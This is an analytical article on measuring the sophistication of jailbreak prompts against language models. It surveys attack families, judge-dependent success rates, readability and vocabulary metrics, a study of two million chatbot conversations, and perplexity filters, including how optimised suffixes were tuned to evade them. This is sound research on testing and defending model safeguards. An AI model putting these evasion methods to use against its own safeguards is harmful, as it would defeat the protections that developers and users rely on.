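# How to measure the sophistication of adversarial prompts

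## Adversarial prompts and what it means to measure them

An adversarial prompt is an input, written by a person or generated by a program, that is meant to make a language model do what its developer has tried to prevent. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt, or a series of them, that gets the model to comply anyway. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts jailbreaks among "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the model's user. It separately classifies attacks in which a third party plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will later read.

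Researchers often describe these attacks as sophisticated or increasingly sophisticated. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks and defences, that attacks have "become increasingly sophisticated", without defining the term. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) use it both for automated searches that often produce unreadable strings and for the templates that attackers devise once plain requests stop working. There is no agreed measure of sophistication. Possible measures range from the length of a prompt to the hours an expert spent finding it, and they may give different results.

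### The main families

Most adversarial prompts belong to one of five families.

- Hand-written framings wrap the request in a story, a role or an argument, so that the model's training to follow instructions pulls against its training to refuse.
- Encodings restate the request in a cipher, an altered spelling or a less common language, which the model can still read but which its safety training may not have covered.
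- Machine-optimised suffixes are strings of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) which a search program attaches to the request and adjusts until the model starts to comply.
- Rewriting by another model hands the job to an attacker model, which rephrases the request repeatedly in the light of the target's answers.
- Multi-turn conversations open with harmless-looking questions and approach the forbidden one over several exchanges.

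The boundaries between families of attacks are loose. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their main mechanism, while Yi and colleagues sort them first by whether the attacker can see inside the model. One well-known multi-turn attack began as manual work, and NIST notes that it has since been automated with a second language model. We can therefore learn little from an attack's family about how hard it was to find.

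### Success rates and judges

Papers most often report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the judge receives the original harmful request and the model's response, and returns true or false. It does not receive the disguised prompt, because the wording may have changed too much for anyone to match the response to the original intent.

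Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a common form of the rate counts requests and not individual responses. Written out, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{t \le K_i} J(q_i, y_{it})$$

where $n$ is the number of harmful requests, $q_i$ is one of them, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt $t$, $K_i$ is the number of attempts made on that request, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. A single success on any attempt is enough. The rate therefore climbs with patience. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 attempts, though no single attempt has become any more effective.

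The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results in three ways. The success rate for translation into rarely used languages was 96.0% when the judge only checked for the absence of stock refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. No single judge was always the strictest. An attack built on nested fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model.

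These gaps may come partly from how each procedure chose which response to score, and the models are too small and old for their rates to guide expectations about current systems. But *JailMeter* (2026) also found large discrepancies when it compared eight judging methods on one dataset. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) formally describes how a judge used in practice can differ from the true criterion of success.

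Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect judge would not measure the effort behind an attack. In their follow-up experiment, for example, they sent plain, undisguised requests to one of the models 100 times each, which is about as unsophisticated as an attack can be. The language-model judge still counted half of the requests as successes.

### Three meanings of "sophisticated"

People who call an attack sophisticated may mean that it is difficult to invent, to use or to defend against. Difficulty of invention is the time, skill and computation needed to first find the attack. Difficulty of use is the time and skill needed to run it once it is known. Difficulty of defence is the effort a developer needs to stop the attack and its close variants without harming ordinary use.

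A master key shows how widely the difficulty of making something, the difficulty of using it and the cost of defending against it can differ. In 2021 an intern at a German prison sent friends a photograph of the prison's master key, according to The Local's *Intern at German prison faces hefty bill after sending photo* (2021). Someone with neither the key nor a picture of it would have struggled to cut a copy. A skilled locksmith could have made one from the photograph, and anybody could then have used it to open a door. The justice ministry had 600 locks replaced immediately, and the intern faced a bill of up to €50,000.

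Some master keys turn as easily as the prison's and cost as much to lock out, but almost anyone could have come up with them. Blaze (2003) warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, a fact sheet from AT&T Labs, that in most master-keyed buildings the holder of one ordinary key could produce the master key with little skill. He knew of no completely effective remedy short of replacing the system. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, an essay on the reaction to his work, Blaze (2003) says that locksmiths, criminals and college students must have found the method long before he did.

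An adversarial prompt can be hard to invent but easy to use and easy to block. A machine-optimised suffix can take a great deal of computation to find but only a few seconds to paste. Yi and colleagues note that such suffixes are often nonsensical, and that filters which look for improbable text reject them easily.

Security certifiers distinguish the first two meanings. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, scores an attack separately for "identification", the work of creating and demonstrating it, and "exploitation", the work of repeating it on another card. When scoring exploitation, evaluators assume that a different attacker has a step-by-step script from the first. If the first attacker has extracted a secret master key common to all the cards, exploitation earns no points.

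The evaluators then add the two scores, which hides some of the difference between them. For elapsed time alone, an attack that took over a month to develop and under an hour to repeat gets 5 + 0 points. One that took between an hour and a day to develop, and between a day and a week to repeat, gets 1 + 4. Both total 5, although the first becomes a far greater nuisance once someone posts the script. The sum measures only the attacker's effort, not how hard the attack is to defend against.

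### The vocabulary of validity

Psychologists faced the same kind of problem with intelligence and anxiety, which also cannot be observed directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) addressed it in general terms through construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is said to measure. They argued that investigators must study construct validity whenever no single criterion or agreed set of test items fully defines the quality being measured. No such criterion or set of items fully defines the sophistication of a prompt, so a score for it needs this kind of study.

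Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, and a school spelling test can illustrate four of them.

- Content evidence: the words on the test are a fair sample of the words that pupils should be able to spell.
- Criterion evidence: the scores agree with a standard that everyone already accepts, such as taking dictation.
- Convergent evidence: a second spelling test, built on a different method, ranks the pupils in much the same order.
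- Discriminant evidence: the scores do not simply follow something else, such as how fast the pupils read.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) established the convergent and discriminant kinds of validity, and stressed that a test can fail by correlating too highly with a measure of something else. Its classic example is a test of "social intelligence". Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, but one of them, on recognising mental states, correlated at 0.47 with a vocabulary test. A score for the sophistication of prompts could fail in the same way if it correlates too highly with their length.

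Measurement can begin without an accepted standard, as Cronbach and Meehl illustrate with the thermometer. People first trusted the mercury column because it roughly matched what felt hot. Observers then found that they agreed well about its readings and that melting points came out nearly constant, and eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained the connection. By then, trust in the thermometer no longer depended on how well it matched what felt hot. Expert opinion about which attacks are clever might be a similar starting point for measuring sophistication.

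Validating a measure of sophistication requires agreement on what the word means, which current talk of sophisticated attacks lacks. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two users of the word "aggressiveness", one who means overt assault and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second user that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. "Sophisticated" has the same problem, so each meaning needs its own validation. If prompts that score high on some measure took longer to find, that supports it as a measure of how difficult attacks are to invent, but not of how difficult they are to defend against.

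Scores in AI evaluation more broadly have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats benchmark and safety scores as proxies, which can improve while the thing they stand for remains uncertain. According to the review, jailbreak success varies with the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the defence.

### Text and process

Some measures describe a prompt's text, including its length, the rarity of its words, its improbability under a language model, and how far a file compressor can shrink it. Anyone with an archive of prompts can compute these, even years later and for millions of prompts. Other measures describe the process that produced the text, including the failed drafts, queries, hours and money that went into it, but an archive of prompts does not contain this information.

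The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show how much of a prompt's history can be missing from its text. Their search for machine-optimised suffixes ran for 250 steps with 512 candidates each, up to 128,000 in total, and produced a twenty-token suffix. When they repeated plain requests, the text that succeeded on a late attempt was identical to the text that had failed on the first. Server logs with times and account names would recover some of this history, but they would not show whether an attacker had rehearsed on another company's model or copied the prompt from a forum.

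How hard a prompt is to defend against depends on the system under attack and on the ordinary traffic that the system has to let through, so it is not a property of the prompt's text or of the attacker's process. One developer's existing filter may stop a prompt that forces another developer to retrain a model.

A statistic of the text is therefore, at best, an indirect sign of any of the three difficulties, and researchers have to check it against records of the actual difficulty. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take the test. This can reveal, for example, that pupils fail a mathematics paper because they misread the questions, in which case their low marks are not evidence of weak mathematics. The equivalent for prompts is to record attackers at work, including their failed attempts.

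### What rests on the answer

Claims about an arms race in jailbreaking appear to conflict. Xu and colleagues describe attacks as growing more sophisticated, while *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) disputes this escalation based on text measures. The two positions may be compatible, since one concerns the methods that researchers develop and the other the wording that users type.

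Reports on safeguards depend on the concept too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares systems by the expert time needed to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, and reports that the highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. These figures measure the time or money needed to develop a working attack. Once someone publishes that attack, other attackers need only the time and money it takes to use it, until the developer blocks it.

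Decisions on publication depend on that difference, and researchers make them with little guidance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics they do not publish, so a finding rated most severe at one company may get a very low rating at another. When they wrote, a shared framework had just begun to emerge, and it covered only cyber misuse.

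Locksmiths had the same argument in 2003. Blaze received angry letters saying both that everyone already knew his method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He thought the two complaints cancelled out. They are easier to reconcile if one concerns how hard the method was to find and the other how hard it would be to use. The trade had found it long before, but publication would make it easy for everyone else to use, while the locks stayed as expensive to replace as ever. Blaze's stronger reply was that the industry had kept the method secret for over half a century while its customers kept buying vulnerable locks, even though resistant designs existed.

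## Length, readability and vocabulary as measures

The simplest measures of sophistication use only the text of a prompt. They are how many words it contains, how hard it is to read and how varied its vocabulary is.

There is a good case for starting with simple counts of a prompt's text. Counting is repeatable, whereas judges of attack success can reach opposite verdicts on the same response. It also works on old logs, for which nobody can reconstruct the attacker's effort, and it takes little computation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, extracted 63 grammatical features, such as the proportion of nouns, in 3 milliseconds per prompt on an ordinary processor. Crude counts can also detect real differences between kinds of text. A classifier that used only those 63 features distinguished prompts from blog posts, Reddit comments and Wikipedia passages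 with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. Using a neural representation of the text's meaning instead gave a score of 0.90.

It is also reasonable to expect an attacker's effort to show in a prompt's wording. If a plain request fails, the attacker may add a cover story and a page of rules, or switch to vocabulary that a filter does not cover. Prompts should then become longer and stranger as defences improve, and an archive spanning several years should show the change.

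### Three simple measures

Word count needs no explanation. Readability formulas estimate how much schooling a reader needs, and the best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which a team under J. Peter Kincaid developed for the US Navy in 1975:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The result is a US school grade, so 12 corresponds to the last year of high school. The type-token ratio measures variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the fragments that a language model reads.

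Two notes to a house-sitter show how the measures behave.

| Note | Words | Grade | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please water the plants on Monday. Please water the plants on Friday." | 12 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| "Kindly irrigate the domestic vegetation on Monday and Friday." | 9 | 12.8 | 1.00 |

The first note has 2 sentences, 12 words (7 different) and 16 syllables. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 16/12 − 15.59, or about 2.5, and its type-token ratio is 7/12. Both notes make the same request. The second is more sophisticated by readability and vocabulary but less so by length, and writing it takes no more skill than looking up synonyms.

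The grade also depends heavily on punctuation, which people often leave out of chat messages. A 40-word message without a full stop counts as one sentence. Splitting the same words into four equal sentences would lower the grade by 0.39 × (40 − 10) = 11.7 school grades. The grade means very little for machine-optimised suffixes, because a string of word fragments and symbols has no correct syllable count.

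### How length distorts vocabulary scores

Longer texts repeat more words, so their type-token ratios tend to be lower. If the first note went on to ask for water on Sunday too, in the same words, its ratio would fall from 0.58 to 0.44, even though the writer's vocabulary hadn't changed.

Linguists describe this pattern with Heaps' law, under which the number of different words $V$ grows more slowly than the length of the text $L$:

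$$V = \alpha L^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{V}{L} = \alpha L^{\beta-1}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

Rosillo-Rodes, San Miguel and Sánchez (2024), in *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora*, found values of $\beta$ between 0.53 and 0.61 in six collections of books, web pages and tweets, each with more than a billion words. With $\beta$ at 0.6, doubling the length of a text cuts the type-token ratio by about a quarter. A single prompt is far shorter than these collections, so its ratio may fall more slowly with length, but it still falls. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) gives a similar warning about several measures of vocabulary richness, and adds that the boundaries between vocabulary diversity, richness and sophistication are not fully clear.

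Researchers have tried to correct measures of lexical diversity for text length for more than a century. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring lexical diversity in texts*, reviewed the results and tested the main corrections on essays and monologues by learners of English. The corrections that worked reduce every text to a common length, for instance by sliding a 50-word window along it and averaging the ratios of distinct words to total words. But the scores then depend on the length the researcher chose, and many prompts are too short for a 50-word window. Bestgen also repeats the linguist Jarvis's warning against choosing an index because it separates strong learners from weak ones, since it may do so for reasons unrelated to diversity. Similarly, an index could separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests only because they differ in length.

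There is some evidence of this problem in prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher type-token ratio in prompts seemed to go with better responses, but the association became much smaller once they controlled for prompt length.

### Two million conversations

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian applied measures of this kind to 2,224,629 conversations between people and language models in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. The conversations come from six public datasets. Three cover the general public: LMSYS (1,000,000 conversations), WildChat (990,372) and OASST2 (65,143). The other three come from people who were more likely to test a model's limits. ShareGPT (90,665) was a site that encouraged users to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", and the last two datasets record contests at the hacker convention DEF CON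 in 2023 (6,399) and 2024 (72,050), where participants probed models for weaknesses. Even in these datasets, most of the conversations the researchers read were not jailbreak attempts.

The researchers identified jailbreaks using automatic toxicity scores from 0 to 1. They labelled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant scored above 0.5, an unsuccessful one if only the user did, and normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful ones and 2,114,400 normal conversations. They sampled up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset and analysed 103,981 in all.

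They scored the messages on twelve metrics, which cover:

- length, including the number of words
- the type-token ratio
- readability, as a consensus of several formulas that include Flesch-Kincaid
- compression, or how far a standard algorithm can shrink the text
- the number of tokens that a language model needs per byte of text
- departures from the usual pattern of word frequencies, in which a few words are very common and most are rare
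- the density of references to people, places and things, as an estimate of the load on working memory
- coherence between one message and the next, and between successive messages from the same speaker
- improbability under a small language model, Gemma-3-1B

With more than 250,000 user messages, even a trivial difference between groups would be statistically significant. Creo and colleagues therefore concentrated on the size of each difference, using Cliff's delta:

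$$\delta = P(X>Y) - P(X<Y)$$

Here $X$ is the score of a random message from one group and $Y$ is the score of a random message from the other. Delta is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 if their scores do not overlap. The researchers treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. At 0.15, ignoring ties, a random message from the first group would outscore one from the second 57.5% of the time.

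Of the 36 comparisons, covering twelve metrics and three pairs of groups, 33 showed negligible differences, including every comparison of readability and of improbability under the language model. The other three were all between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, with deltas of 0.20 for length in words, −0.18 for the type-token ratio and −0.16 for compression, where a lower score means that the text shrinks more. A successful jailbreak message was longer than a normal one about 60% of the time, and slightly more repetitive. The mean delta across all 36 comparisons was 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.085, but the mean is a poor summary because positive and negative differences cancel out.

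These three differences may all reflect a difference in length, because longer texts have lower type-token ratios and, in this dataset, longer messages also tended to score lower on compression.

Creo and colleagues also looked for change over time in WildChat, the only dataset with suitable dates. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages barely changed, with mean deltas of −0.025 and −0.04. The toxicity of the assistant's responses fell in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed lower, which the researchers attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

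Finally, they tested whether complexity follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, as with personal wealth. For each metric and type of conversation, they compared a power-law fit with exponential and lognormal fits. None of the 36 cases met their criterion for a power law, and they read this as a sign of natural limits on how jailbreaks develop.

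They conclude that users are "stuck" near the complexity of ordinary conversation, perhaps for linguistic or cognitive reasons. In their view, human ingenuity is limited while defences keep improving, so there is no endless arms race. They add that truly novel and complex jailbreaks may come only from academic research, which would make publishing one unusually dangerous. Cebrian and other colleagues had earlier used a compression-based measure and found that harmful conversations were more complex than harmless ones.

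### From similar wording to limited ingenuity

The toxicity labels probably exclude many of the attacks that people would call sophisticated. If someone politely asks for help with a scene in a novel and the model replies with usable instructions for a crime, the conversation counts as normal because the user's message is not toxic. Someone who swears at the chatbot over a bad recipe, however, counts as having attempted a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that produces harmful content, regardless of intent, because intent is hard to measure reliably. But their labels depart from that definition by also requiring the user's message to be toxic. Fictional framings, ciphers and gradual conversations help attackers avoid openly offensive requests, so the best-disguised attacks are the most likely to be mislabelled as normal.

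On the general platforms, these misplaced attacks would hardly affect the scores of normal conversations, which vastly outnumber them, but the jailbreak group would lose its most carefully worded attacks. Scoring one message at a time also misses the skill in an attack that spreads a request over ten innocuous messages, because that skill lies in the sequence. Only the two coherence metrics compare one message with another.

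The largest differences in the study were between the two DEF CON contests, at −0.45 for conversation length and 0.39 for compression. Creo and colleagues see this as support for their view, because specialists and the general public mostly differed much less. It is also a reason to doubt the metrics, because the ingenuity of one hacker community is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, while the rules, interface and set tasks may well have. If such changes can move a score more than twice as much as jailbreaking does, small differences between groups from six platforms are hard to interpret.

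The absence of power laws also does not establish a limit. Exponential and lognormal distributions have no upper bound either, although very high values are rarer under them than under a power law. The type-token ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, so its distribution would have a ceiling however inventive attackers became.

A more basic problem is that the main result has two possible explanations. Jailbreaks may be as simple as ordinary messages, or these metrics may be unable to detect what makes a jailbreak sophisticated. Scoring attacks that took a known amount of effort to find, and checking whether the harder ones score higher, could help settle this, but the study did not do so. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (2026) includes a small check of this kind for length. It found almost no correlation between the length of successful prompts and the number of queries needed.

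Creo and colleagues illustrate their surprise with the example of a bank, which one would expect to be much harder to rob than to withdraw money from. But their data could be missing the planning behind an attack, just as a robber's note to the cashier may be shorter and plainer than a withdrawal slip because it leaves out the planning.

The researchers acknowledge that no single metric captures complexity, that their data cover only what users tried during the study period, and that experts could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks for laypeople to copy. The finding of stability over time also rests on one dataset from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, so it cannot show how people attack current models.

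In its defence, the study used twelve metrics, and most correlated only weakly with one another, which suggests that they capture different properties of the text. The sceptical explanation holds only if all twelve missed the difference. Some families of attack should stand out on at least one metric. For example, machine-optimised suffixes are highly improbable text, and elaborate role-play templates are long. If large numbers of openly toxic users had adopted either, the study would probably have detected it. A company that runs a public chatbot also has good reason to care about what most of its users type, not only what a specialist could devise.

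This defence works for common behaviour but not for rare attacks. If one jailbreak message in a hundred were more complex than every normal message, and the rest were no different from normal ones, delta would be about 0.01, far below the cut-off. Yet a single such attack could matter a great deal if other people copied it. The study is good evidence that openly toxic messages in these logs were worded much like other messages, but it provides little evidence of how ingenious jailbreakers are.

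### Readability formulas on ordinary text

Even a perfect readability formula would measure only how hard a prompt is to read, which may have little to do with how hard it was to invent. Recent tests also suggest that existing formulas measure reading difficulty poorly.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated with the ratings at only 0.16, and six of the eight formulas were below 0.3. The best formula, which counts unfamiliar words, reached 0.37, while the best of five language models reached 0.56. Among ten collections of scientific summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked abstracts of computer science papers as the second most readable, ahead of all six collections written for journalists or the general public, while the language model ranked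 those abstracts last.

A children's summary about wind power got a readability grade of 16.5, well into university level, partly because it used long but familiar words such as "electricity". A medical abstract full of barely explained acronyms got 10.0, because acronyms are short. An attacker could therefore lower a prompt's grade while making it harder to understand, by replacing plain words with obscure abbreviations.

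Cachola and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. First, the formulas came mostly from education, where "readable" means suitable for a certain number of years of schooling rather than clear enough for a lay adult to follow the main point. Second, the formulas measure even suitability for schooling badly, because they count syllables and do not account for how much background a reader needs. Both problems would also apply to prompts. The study covers only English summaries of scientific papers, and Cachola and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to school materials.

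Other comparisons had similar results. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) tested a range of measures on five datasets and found that those using language models agreed better with human judgments than surface formulas did, though still far from perfectly. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) found that readability measures correlate mostly with others of the same type. Agreement between two formulas is therefore weak evidence that either measures difficulty, because both may rely on the same inputs, such as word length. For the same reason, the consensus score that Creo and colleagues used may keep errors that its component formulas share.

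Length is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, gave 16 people a slider that changed the complexity of a chatbot's answers. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon and 12 wanted shorter text. Yet in a separate test of how well models adjust their answers, some responses grew longer while their jargon and information decreased, apparently because a simple explanation can take more words. Similarly, a jailbreak might be long because it spells everything out.

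*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, which comes from eye movements. It tested whether changes in readability scores predict changes in reading effort, using recordings of 638 adults who read paragraphs from 30 newspaper articles. Each paragraph had an original and a simplified version. The measures of effort were how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they went back. Traditional formulas, commercial scoring systems and recent language models all predicted changes in these measures poorly.

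Most of the formulas looked better in comparisons of different texts than in comparisons of two versions of the same text, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the topic. Jailbreaks often differ from ordinary chat in subject as well as wording, so a fairer test would compare a disguised request with a plain version of the same request.

Simple properties of words, such as length and frequency, mostly matched or beat the best readability scores. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it. Surprisal is closely related to perplexity.

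## Perplexity as a measure

Perplexity averages surprisal over a whole text. For a text of $n$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and a language model that assigns each token a probability $p$ in the light of the earlier ones,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose a model reads "Please water the plants" as four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The surprisals, −log *p*, are 3.00, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.92. Their average is 1.73, so the perplexity is exp(1.73), or about 5.6. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had chosen each token from 5.6 equally likely options. If the last token were "giraffes", with a probability of 0.0004, the perplexity would rise to 31.6, even though the other three tokens are the same.

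Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a prompt, so ordinary text can dilute a strange passage. For example, if a 20-token string with a perplexity of 5,000 is attached to 180 tokens of prose with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 35. Some filters therefore divide the prompt into short windows and use the highest perplexity found in any window.

The score also depends on which model assigns the probabilities. Yi and colleagues note that papers on attacks usually compute perplexity with the model under attack, while papers on defences more often use one model for every prompt. A score of 200 may therefore mean quite different things in different papers.

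Even with a fixed model, a small change to a text can greatly change its perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The paper warns against using perplexity to judge whether a reader would notice an attack.

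### The first filters

The machine-optimised suffixes of 2023 looked nothing like the hand-written jailbreaks of the time. Their strangeness, which perplexity could measure, was easy to see as a sign of technical advance.

For *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 such prompts for 67 harmful requests. This took 50 hours on one data-centre GPU, or about 45 minutes per request. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 when scored with GPT-2. All exceeded 200 except those that still ended in the search program's starting string, a row of exclamation marks. Those scored below 18, because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict.

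The best single perplexity cut-off was 997, which the misspelt film review would also have exceeded. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, and high scores tended to come from very short phrases, code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test set, it detected 355 of 359 machine-optimised prompts but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by hand.

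*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter that rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest found in a standard collection of plain harmful requests. On five small models, at most 1% of the prompts with optimised suffixes passed this filter, and none passed a version that checked windows of ten tokens. The first filter also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed version about 9%, which the researchers considered too many for a filter that discards whatever it flags.

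Jain and colleagues then changed the search program to look for low perplexity as well as compliance. As they increased the weight on perplexity, its success rate soon fell below that of plain requests with no suffix. At a moderate weight, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised average success from 32% to 52%. They blamed the weakness of the available search programs and left open whether better ones would overcome the filter.

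### Is high or low perplexity the sophisticated kind?

Researchers disagree about whether high or low perplexity indicates a more sophisticated prompt. In their study of two million conversations, Creo and colleagues count less probable text, which has higher perplexity, as more complex. Yi and colleagues call attacks with low perplexity "increasingly noteworthy" because filters tend to miss them. *One Leak Away* (2025) likewise treats a perplexity below 150 as evidence that a jailbreak reads naturally, and calls this desirable for an attacker.

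Each view fits part of the evidence from 2023. Gibberish suffixes came from a search that few people could have done by hand, which favours the view that improbable text is advanced. But the search programs of the time could rarely produce a suffix that was both probable and effective, so a fluent suffix that worked would have been the greater achievement.

Neither high nor low perplexity works as a measure of sophistication across families of attack. A typing error can have higher perplexity than a carefully written cover story, and a role-play prompt copied from a forum has lower perplexity than a suffix that took 45 minutes of GPU time to find. Fluency was an achievement only for search programs, because people had been writing fluent jailbreaks from the start.

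The disagreement also complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose half of all jailbreaks were gibberish, with higher perplexity than any normal message, and the other half were so formulaic that they had lower perplexity than any normal message. Cliff's delta, the measure of difference that Creo and colleagues used, would be zero. The distributions they plotted overlap heavily, so their logs show nothing this extreme, but a negligible delta for perplexity doesn't rule out differences that cancel out.

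### Running the same attacks under a limit

A more informative test keeps the attack method fixed and varies how improbable its prompts are allowed to be. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues did this on ten open-weight models in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024). They describe perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy", because filters are common and many attack methods are already designed to produce fluent text.

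One scoring model was built so that a prompt gets the same score whichever language model it targets. It is much simpler than the models under attack and uses only the frequencies of pairs of tokens. From a trillion tokens of text, it estimates how often each token follows the one before it. Anyone can look up which pair made a prompt improbable.

The researchers set the limit at a perplexity of 38,276, and 99.9% of natural text falls below it. This figure is on a different scale from the 997 of Alon and Kamfonas, because a model that predicts each token from only the one before it predicts text far less well than the GPT-2 model they used.

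They then adapted existing attacks to stay within the limit and ran them again. Two of these attacks search for a suffix. Random search tries random changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying, while the gradient method uses the model's internal calculations to choose promising changes. In a third attack, another language model rewrites the request. The average success rates were as follows.

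| Attack | Without the limit | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gradient method | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by another model | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The perplexity limit lowered the success rate of random search by seven percentage points and that of the gradient method by four. It did not lower the success rate of rewriting, presumably because a language model writes probable text anyway. Even with the limit, random search was nearly three times as successful as the gradient method without it.

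These models are older, so their success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but comparing the columns still helps in judging the measure. The attacker's basic method and the target are the same in both columns, and only the permitted perplexity differs. A low score therefore shows that the attacker accepted a constraint, not how hard the attack was to invent.

The adapted suffixes have perplexity just below the defender's threshold but still do not read as fluent text. Their perplexity mainly reflects where the defender set the threshold, rather than what the attacker would have written without one.

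### What the limit cost the attacker

One could reply that a constraint is still informative if it is hard for the attacker to meet. An attack that works under a strict constraint has succeeded where a cruder one might fail, and the averages above don't show how much harder this was on some models than on others.

Boreiko and colleagues measured the filter's effect on random search against Llama 2 7B, using the first 50 requests. The success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.62, and the computation rose from 3.42 × 10¹⁶ to 5.17 × 10¹⁶ basic arithmetic operations, about one and a half times as much. When the filter used the target model's own perplexity instead, the computation rose to 2.34 × 10¹⁷ operations, nearly seven times the original. These effects are substantial and support the reply.

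With a stricter threshold that only 95% of natural text could pass, random search succeeded about 25% of the time. But this filter would reject 5% of natural text instead of 0.1%, turning away fifty times as many innocent prompts. Even the lenient version rejected 69% of plain requests in Finnish. Those requests are not sophisticated, and their perplexity is high because of the mix of languages in the scoring model's data.

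Keeping a prompt under a perplexity limit can make an attack succeed less often and take more computation, but neither effect is visible in the prompt. Two prompts could both score 30,000 on the token-pair scale even though one is an odd but ordinary message that somebody typed in a minute and the other is a suffix that took 50% more computation to produce because of the limit. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run the attack with and without the limit and record the lost successes and the added computation, which measures the attacker's process and not the text.

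### Newer attacks and models

Work from 2026 mostly finds that perplexity filters do little against fluent attacks, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Its perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The prompts' perplexity scores were at or below the range for harmless prompts.

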